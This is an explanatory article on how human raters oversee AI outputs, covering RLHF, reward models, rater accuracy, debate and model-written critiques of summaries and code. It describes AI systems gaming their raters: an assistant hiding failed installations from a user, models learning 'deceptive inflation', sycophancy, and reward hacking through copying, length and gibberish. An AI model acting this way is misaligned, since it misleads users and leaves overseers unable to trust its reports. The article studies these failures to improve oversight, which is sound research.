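# Human oversight of AI outputs that can and cannot be checked against their source

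## What it means to check an output against its input

Human oversight of AI outputs means having people judge what an AI system produces. Developers use these judgments to measure how good the system is and to train it further. The people who judge are called raters (some papers say labelers, annotators or evaluators). How useful a rater's judgment is depends a good deal on what the rater can compare the output with.

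If a language model summarizes a news article and gives the wrong year for a company's bankruptcy, anyone can find the mistake by reading the article. The same model might also forecast whether another company will go bankrupt next year. Its reasoning may be poor, but the outcome isn't known yet, so a rater who has to score the forecast today is mostly scoring how sensible it sounds. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew a similar contrast in passing in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wrote that an inaccurate news summary is "easy to notice (one simply has to read the original article)", but expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and to have worse consequences.

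The text, image or recording that an output is supposed to be faithful to is its source. An output is checkable against the input when a rater can find its errors by comparing it with a source the rater can see and understand. Plenty of real tasks fail one half of that condition and meet the other, so it helps to separate four situations:

1. The source is in view and quick to read, like a short article beside its summary.
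2. A source exists, but this rater cannot use it. It is a 400-page book, or it is in Finnish, or whoever built the rating page left it off.
3. There is no source, but an outcome will come. By the end of next year anyone can score the bankruptcy forecast.
4. The outcome never comes, or nobody can trace it to the output. Someone follows a model's advice to change jobs and is unhappy a year later. Whether the old job would have been worse, no one finds out.

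A task's category can change with the rater, the time available and the interface. A translation from Finnish is easy to check only if the rater reads Finnish, and checking the summary of a novel may take a free weekend rather than ten minutes. In a well-known robotics case, the interface misled the evaluator. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and the evaluator gave positive feedback because the hand seemed on screen to be holding it, when it was only in front of it. A second camera angle might have prevented the mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the case to show how feedback goes wrong when the evaluator holds a false belief about what the AI did.

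Raters can check only part of their judgment of a summary against the source. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score accuracy, meaning whether the summary's statements are in the original post, separately from coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary keeps. Raters can check accuracy by reading the post, but they still have to decide which points are important and how much extra length a detail is worth, a trade-off that Stiennon and colleagues describe as arbitrary. A summary can therefore mislead through its selection of points even if every sentence is true, and a rater who checks it line by line will pass it.

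### A source is not a test

A computer can test some outputs for correctness, and much of the training literature sorts tasks by whether such a test exists. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if its correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive answer, as with a math problem or executable code, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. A summary fits neither category well. Its overall quality is partly a matter of taste, but whether the source article dates a bankruptcy to 2019 or 2021 is a matter of fact. Being checkable against the input is therefore a separate property, and the check requires a person or another model to do the reading.

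Automated tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer, but many goals, such as good documentation, are hard to express as a scoring rule, according to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes ("PRs", or pull requests) and decided whether they would accept them. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged, and METR scales its scores to that baseline.

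A passing test is a proxy for good code, and models can exploit proxies. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, forecasts the risk by domain. The risk is low for exact-match math, where passing the check is nearly the same as meeting the goal. It is much higher for automatic scores of how a model searches the web, because a model can score well without searching well, even though a program can compute these scores just as reliably.

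### How raters' choices become training

Raters' judgments shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce outputs that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on automatic tests. The version described by Stiennon and colleagues has three steps, and its outline has changed little since.

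First, people compare. A rater sees a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picks the better one.

Second, developers train a reward model, a model that learns from those choices to score outputs in the raters' place. For each comparison the training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_c$ the summary the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks $y_c$. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimizing the average loss over tens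 of thousands of comparisons trains the reward model to predict what raters choose. The formula has no term for whether a summary is true, so if raters reliably prefer a fluent summary with a wrong date, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give that summary the higher score.

Third, the language model itself trains by trial and error to raise its reward:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

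The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model it started from, which was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 2.3 and the reward drops by $2.3\beta$. The average of this log ratio over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ, so the second term is called the KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger.

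Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The reward model's scores mean little for outputs far from that training data, and when the researchers optimized too hard for high scores, human raters judged the summaries worse. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers such over-optimization unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model, and notes that the KL penalty was still the most popular way to limit it in 2026. The concern about unfamiliar outputs goes away when a fixed rule does the scoring, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the penalty altogether when they train models on math problems.

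The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model predicts raters' approval well, but it cannot correct the raters, who may approve some outputs by mistake.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out where this leads when raters see only part of what happened. In their example an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages to a place where the user won't see them. Faced with a log that shows no errors, the user has to guess whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failed installation. If the user guesses charitably, the clean log wins the comparison, and the assistant learns to hide errors. To state this generally, let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, let $O(s)$ be the part of it the rater observes, and let $B$ be the rater's belief about what really happened, given those observations. The rater's choices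 then reveal

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\,[G(s')]$$

which is how good the events look. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. For a rater who sees everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ coincide, and nothing goes wrong on this score. Otherwise the trained model may fall short of the best possible one, and the authors prove that it then does at least one of two things: it looks better than it is to a greater degree than the best model would ("deceptive inflation"), or it pays a real cost to make a good impression ("overjustification").

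The proof assumes that raters choose according to a simple probabilistic rule. Real raters don't, but the authors argue that this makes their analysis optimistic, if anything. They also show that a developer who knew the raters' beliefs exactly could sometimes recover $G$ from the same feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* pursues this idea but acknowledges that precise models of human beliefs are not realistic.

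### Accuracy, agreement and approval

Rater accuracy, agreement and approval are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches a more reliable standard, such as the judgment of experts with unlimited time or the later outcome. Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict. Approval is how often they accept or prefer an output, and it is the only one of the three that RLHF pushes up. Approval and accuracy already differ in the comparison data. Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often incorrect but better than the alternatives, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

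In an invented example, raters approve 90% of correct answers whether or not they have the source. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approve as correct, is 30% with the source and 85% without it. A confident tone adds 10 percentage points to the approval rate for both right and wrong answers.

| Invented answer | Approval with the source | Approval without it |
|---|---|---|
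| Correct, plain | 90% | 90% |
| Correct, confident | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 85% |
| Wrong, confident | 40% | 95% |

When raters have the source, being correct adds 60 points of approval and sounding confident adds 10. Without the source, being correct adds only 5 points and sounding confident still adds 10, so a confident wrong answer scores 95 and a plain correct one scores 90. The raters are as careful as before and like confidence exactly as much. Any other trait that pleases raters could replace confidence in this example, including sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy.

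Raters can agree more often even as they become less accurate. If half of the plain answers are correct and each rater decides independently at the rates above, raters with the source are right 80% of the time and two of them agree 70% of the time. Without the source, accuracy falls to 52.5%, close to chance, but agreement rises to 78% because raters approve most answers, whether or not they are correct. A developer who monitored only agreement would conclude that the rating had improved.

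The KL formula shows how these differences in approval change the model's behavior. Lambert derives the model that best balances reward and penalty by multiplying the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Let the reward $r$ be the approval rate as a fraction, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. With the source, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{6}$, about 400. Without it, the factor is $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6, compared with 2.7 for the confident tone. A model that starts with even odds of being right ends up right more than 99% of the time with the source and 62% of the time without it.

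The example overstates the conflict between rewarding correctness and rewarding confidence. An answer that is both correct and confident earns both rewards. They conflict mainly when the model is uncertain, as it often is in forecasts and advice, because an honest answer would then hedge.

### Supervising work that people cannot evaluate

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A rater may lack the time to check an output, as in the earlier definition, or the ability, as in the later one.

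*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria on which experts agree, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can recognize a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down a full rule for doing so. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Training on approval is then worse than adding noise, because it removes the errors reviewers notice and keeps those they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors. The paper focuses on safety work for very capable AI, where finding out by experience could be catastrophic.

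One family of remedies gives the rater an AI assistant. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that this assumes the help is easier to judge than the original work. For instance, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In another proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

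The evidence for debate is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy in choosing between two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose wrongly 42.4% of the time. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, the paper's stand-in for ordinary RLHF, made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly did not improve by a comparable amount, which matters because developers would like to automate the judging.

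In the older studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat the single adviser when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from debaters showing pieces of a source to someone who can't see it, in which case debate would have less to offer on a forecast.

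Debate can also be used to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used it with an AI judge and found less reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. In preliminary runs, though, the critic soon dominated by writing at length, because the judge favored long answers. The paper warns that results may differ on tasks people find hard to evaluate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, none of these methods had a documented use in production at a leading AI company as of October 2026.

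Progress on the problem is hard to measure because counting the raters' mistakes requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to use tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, and measure how much closer a method brings the layperson's judgments to the expert's. The other is to use finished research too recent for the model to have seen in training. Showing a source to some raters and hiding it from others works on the same principle, and it needs no experts if the source is short enough.

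## Short summaries rated beside the original post

Short summaries are among the easiest AI outputs to check, because a rater can read the whole source in a minute or two. The 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues is still the fullest account of people rating summaries to train models. Its models are very weak by current standards, but the paper remains useful because it describes its raters in unusual detail, and raters have changed less than models have.

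### Choosing and training the raters

The posts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary, labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Tokens are the word pieces in which language models process text, and 48 of them make roughly 35 words. The researchers chose this narrow range to keep length from swaying the raters. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships, so a typical source was a few paragraphs that anyone could follow without expertise, on a subject such as a boyfriend who plays too many video games.

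The researchers first compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements. Then they wrote instructions, hired raters through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, and gave them paid training. On some practice comparisons, raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The researchers paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers fired the weakest performers as the work went on.

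Before comparing two summaries, raters had to read them without the post and write down what each seemed to say. Stiennon and colleagues found that these notes, which they call "naive interpretations", exposed ambiguities that a rater might miss after reading the post. Suppose a summary reads "My sister told my mom she has to move out." Someone who has just read the post knows who is moving, and may not notice that the sentence is ambiguous. Seeing the source helps raters judge accuracy but can make it harder for them to judge clarity. The researchers cared about both because they wanted a summary to convey the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary.

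After that the raters saw the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, which also recorded how confident they were.

### What an agreement rate measures

When comparing summaries from one small model, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained model.

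These figures measure only agreement, because the researchers' verdict is not a more reliable standard than the raters'. The researchers agreed with one another no more often than the raters agreed with them. They had also trained and selected the raters to agree with them, so the raters would have picked up any blind spots the researchers had, which would have raised the figure. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or it may only have persuaded them to adopt the same view.

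Pooling several raters helped somewhat. The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater in the same data. If each rater matched independently with probability 0.72 on every comparison, the majority would match with probability

$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

The smaller gain suggests that raters' choices were nearly random on some comparisons, or that raters tended to disagree with the researchers in the same direction. Voting corrects individual mistakes but not a bias that raters share. The researchers usually collected one verdict per comparison because they preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

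In one example of the disagreements, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says, and mentions the bridal party. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is entirely accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three the second. The post is enough to determine which summary contains a false statement, but not how to weigh that against missing the point. A single preference combines both judgments, so nobody can work out from a 77% agreement rate how often raters got the factual one right.

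### Copying

This care was a response to an earlier failure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles using 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. But the models had become "smart copiers", in the paper's words. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and their main skill was skipping irrelevant openings. The first three sentences of the source did slightly better with the raters than the models' summaries did.

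It isn't obvious that the copying was reward hacking, because it made the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the copying models were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19, as it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had not told them to penalize copying, so the copying was to some extent what the researchers had asked for.

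That doesn't explain why the raters also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters worked fast by mainly looking for copying, since spotting a copied sentence is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. OpenAI likewise said the models were probably exploiting simple heuristics that raters relied on. On Reddit posts, the researchers' own choices matched the raters' only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would have produced 25% agreement. New ratings fed into training continuously, which made quality control harder, and the researchers didn't catch the problem in time.

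Raters in the 2020 project also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which raters scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Preferring the copied sentences was reasonable in these cases, and some of the 2019 raters may have had equally good reasons, at least on news.

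The defense is much weaker on Reddit. The 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but the trained raters of 2020 gave low marks to summaries made of opening sentences. For the post about the boyfriend and his video games, such a summary included only that the couple had been dating happily for a year. It scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall. The larger of the two models trained on the 2020 feedback copied slightly less than its counterpart trained by imitation, with a 46% overlap in word pairs compared with 49%. The 2020 project also had larger models and better-filtered reference summaries, among other differences, but better instructions and closer contact with raters are the most likely reasons that copying stopped earning high ratings.

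### Length and over-optimization

Length was harder to get rid of. Raters preferred the summaries of the larger 2020 model, which had 6.7 billion adjustable parameters, to the posters' own about 70% of the time. But the model had also learned to write toward the upper end of the limit. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a model of the raters' choices that can be written as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \lambda \log(\ell_A / \ell_B)\big)$$

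Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two systems that wrote the summaries, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the summaries' lengths, $\lambda$ is the effect of length, and $\sigma$ again turns the total into a probability. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the preference that length does not explain. The win rate then fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's lead over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

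Some of that third was surely legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and feedback training improved coverage most. The adjustment removes credit for extra information as well as for padding, so it may well overcorrect.

A separate test gives clearer evidence that the reward model was biased toward length. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people and the reward model choose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. The reward model favored length more than the raters did, and training optimizes for the reward model's preferences.

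Further optimization makes the problem much worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, relaxing the KL penalty as they went, and asked raters to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the models drifted further, the reward model's predicted preference for their summaries kept rising while raters' actual preference fell, until the two were anti-correlated.

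The models the researchers kept had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points. A model with a divergence of 250 wrote a summary of a post about a broken fridge that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended in "pls halp". Its summaries of quite different posts followed nearly the same template, though most still conveyed the rough gist.

No rater would be fooled by this text, and most could reject it without reading the post. The fault was in the reward model, which had not been trained on such text. This kind of reward hacking can still occur when a task is checkable, but new comparisons by the same raters expose it at once. The copying in 2019 was different because the raters themselves approved of it. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with the same people whose choices trained it can show that the training worked, but can't show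 that those choices captured what the developers wanted.

But the reward model responded to more than length and style. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. A swapped summary is usually about as fluent as the original, so the model presumably had to use the post to tell them apart. It also preferred people's small improvements to summaries 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). Correcting "loved" to "liked" in one summary raised its score by 0.82. But the model also made mistakes, such as lowering another summary's score by 0.64 after a correction from losing a friend to losing a phone. A smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with a pointless "What should I do?" at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

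Despite these flaws, the learned score was a better target than ROUGE, the standard automatic score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Both scores became unreliable measures of quality as summaries were optimized for them, but ROUGE did so sooner, and the summaries optimized for it never got as good.

### Missed errors and false alarms

The 2020 project recorded which summaries raters preferred, but not how many false statements they overlooked. More recent studies have estimated that number by re-checking human verdicts against the source.

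Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked 500 short news summaries that earlier raters had judged consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, erring on the side of too many, and the researchers checked each suggestion themselves. They found real errors in 128 of the 500, about a quarter. Raters had also missed errors in summaries that they had rightly rejected. Across the whole collection, the number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

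Part of the explanation may be that people judge a summary as a whole. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one scores 0, the verdict should be the minimum score. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 but an average of 0.67, which feels like a pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that raters' verdicts behave more like the average. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of rated summaries. In two collections, the human verdicts tracked the average more closely than the minimum whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

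That could still be an artifact of mistakes by the models, since one wrong flag can change a minimum completely but an average only a little. So the researchers also looked at the flagged sentences. Among summaries that people had approved, the share in which all five models flagged a sentence was 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% in the four collections. A person reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed 61 of 78 as unsupported. The samples are small, and some of the errors are stray website text, but the collections differ widely. How the rating was set up may matter as much as who did it. Stiennon and colleagues told their raters that any unsupported statement, however small, capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7. Without such a rule, adding one invented sentence to an otherwise true summary may lower its rating very little.

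Raters also sometimes object to claims that the source supports. In the news collection, someone objected that the source didn't support the phrase "the past decade" in a summary about school closures, although the article covered the school years from 2006–07 to 2015–16. (The same person correctly objected to "almost half", since 89 closures out of 157 is more than half.) *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how common such false alarms can be. Two experts re-examined the cases where language models disagreed with the human label, without seeing either verdict, and concluded that 16.9% of the human labels in a sample of summaries were wrong. Only 10.6% of the original labels were "consistent". Even if every one of those was a missed error, the remaining 6.3 points, over a third of the mistakes, must have been supported summaries that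 raters had marked as inconsistent.

A rater who compares a summary only with its source will mark a fact as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it, even if the fact is true. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), this penalizes human writers more than models, because people more often add background on purpose and models more often make it up. When summaries were checked against outside knowledge, human-written ones scored higher than model-written ones, whereas earlier studies that used only the source had found the reverse. Some of the extra information for which the 2020 raters marked down the news highlights may have been accurate.

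Marking the exact errors in a text is harder than judging the text overall. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which covers several kinds of text, researchers confirmed about half of the errors that language models had marked. Even though the human raters had passed a qualifying test, their marks overlapped with the confirmed ones by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a lenient one.

The most discouraging results come from a travel site's hotel "highlights", AI-written snippets that a rater can check against the hotel's description. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) recruited 124 native English speakers with good records on a crowdwork platform, ran three pilot studies, and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which was a highlight mentioning views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the raters passed. Company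 experts reviewed 60 of the passages that raters had marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them.

Promotional phrases make hotel highlights harder to judge than news, and these raters did only ten items each, without the months of feedback that the 2020 raters had. But the false alarms were worse for longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that raters marked a fact as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though they were encouraged to use the search function. If so, a model trained on these judgments would score better by keeping the source's wording, because copied sentences are the easiest to find. Hurried raters could therefore bring back the copying seen in 2019, even if they don't prefer copied text.

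## Model-written critiques of summaries

Raters who have the source in front of them still miss errors, as the rechecked news summaries showed. They may be unable to recognize the errors, or they may never look closely at the right sentence. If they aren't looking, pointing to the sentence should help a lot. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training a language model to write critiques, which are statements of specific flaws in an output, and giving the critiques to raters who were checking summaries. The model is long obsolete, but people had planted some of the flaws on purpose, so the researchers could count how many of those the raters missed.

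### Eight suggestions beside the passage

Each summary covered one topic in a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The story's narrator eventually thanks "Minecraft Steve", and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

For the main experiment the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected help to matter more on longer texts. They collected three kinds of answer: one by the model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one in which the same person had hidden a flaw. They asked for severe flaws that would take readers a long time to find, such as contradicting something the passage only implies. Six raters who had never seen the passage then each took one answer and listed every flaw they could find.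 Three worked alone, one on each kind of answer. The other three also saw eight critiques (fewer if some were duplicates), which the model had written with access to the passage. These raters could adopt a critique with a click and edit it.

| | Raters alone | Raters with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which raters found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
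| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading answers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Unaided raters found at least one flaw in 54% of model answers. Nobody knows how many of those answers really had flaws, so this figure doesn't show what share of the flawed answers the raters caught. Their detection rate can be measured with the planted flaws. Without help, raters who had the source and no time limit found 27% of them, and even with help they missed more than half. These flaws were designed to be hard to find, so raters presumably catch ordinary errors more often.

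Raters had no time limit, but they may not have read each passage in full. The researchers told them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. In an earlier trial, raters spent an average of 6.3 minutes on each answer, with or without eight critiques. Reading 1,500 to 2,900 words at 250 words a minute takes 6 to 12 minutes, so if the passages in that trial were about that long, many raters must have skimmed. The experiment therefore measures what people do when they may take as long as they like, not what they could find if they read everything carefully.

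The model had learned to write critiques by imitating those from the same pool of raters, so it mostly pointed out flaws that the raters would have written down themselves if they had noticed them. With its help, they found more flaws in about the same time, which suggests that they had been overlooking flaws they were able to recognize. Even with the source, a rater has to compare the right sentence of the summary with the right sentence of the passage to find an error, and raters evidently skip many of those comparisons.

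A small side experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers highlighted quotations that supported each critique, raters did not find more flaws but saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretch of text that the critique shared with the passage, which requires no language model, saved almost as much time.

For training, the drop in the average rating may matter more than the number of flaws, because a reward model trained on the unaided ratings would score these answers too generously. The size of this error is unclear, since most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, and most concerned things the summary left out. Critiques about inaccurate statements increased only modestly.

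### Whether raters accepted bad critiques

Anyone who sees eight critiques of a summary may start agreeing with them. The researchers couldn't rule this out on ordinary answers, because a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a poor one. So they asked the people who had written the misleading answers, and who knew what was wrong with them, to judge which of the raters' critiques were valid. These writers accepted 73% of the critiques from unaided raters and 71% of those from aided raters, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

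This is good evidence, but its scope is limited. If those percentages apply to all the critiques, invalid ones also became more common, rising from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per answer. More importantly, the test included no flawless answers. On a flawless answer, every suggestion would be wrong, and a rater who trusted the critic would do the most damage.

Finding flaws is also a different task from the comparisons that RLHF usually relies on. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving raters critiques while they compared answers, and measured their accuracy against the pooled verdicts of five unaided people. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate, but model-written ones produced a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers dropped the setup because it needed too much labeling. They never trained a model on the aided ratings, so they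 did not test whether finding the extra flaws would lead to better summaries.

### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how, and a model might likewise give a bad summary a low score without being able to write a useful critique of it. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how large the gap was between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it can describe.

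They had trained the same model both to estimate the probability that an answer contains a flaw and to write a critique of it. To compare the two abilities, they drew two answers to the same question and let each ability pick the better one. Write $d(a)$ for the model's estimate that answer $a$ is flawed, and $s(a)$ for how severe a flaw people see in the model's critique of $a$, with the lowest severity for an unhelpful critique. If $Q$ is the average quality of the chosen answers, then

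$$\text{gap} = Q\big(\text{answer with lower } d\big) - Q\big(\text{answer with lower } s\big)$$

Suppose the model puts the probability of a flaw at 90% for one answer and 30% for the other, but its only criticism of the worse answer is that a comma is misplaced, when the comma is correct. The model's estimates identify the better answer, but its critique gives a person no reason to prefer either one. If this happens often, the gap is positive.

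On summaries, the gap between models' ability to detect flaws and their ability to criticize them was positive, and it stayed about the same size as models grew. Larger models were better at criticizing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, but they were also better at detecting flaws. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because a checker vets each critique, so a lucky guess still counts.

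The model's estimate may rest on cues other than flaws, so it doesn't establish that the model detected flaws and left them unreported. For instance, the researchers suggest that a model could recognize the style of a writer whose answers tend to draw complaints. The researchers also used human ratings as the standard of quality, and the other half of their paper showed that human raters miss many flaws.

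If the gap is real, it limits how much critiques can help training, because raters would keep approving answers whose flaws the critic cannot explain.

### Real and invented bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Code has no source text as a summary does, but a reviewer can read the request, run the program and look up the manual, so code is among the easiest kinds of technical work to check.

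In one example of a useful critique, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly objected that a similarly named folder would pass. For example, a path starting with "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir".

To train the critic, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than usual because they knew at least one bug that a good critique had to mention. The researchers used those ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

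The critic was compared with the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the critic's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. An earlier rater had already caught those natural bugs, so the set leaned toward errors that people can see. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results first to short reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs, so much of the problem, as with the summaries, was that people stopped looking.

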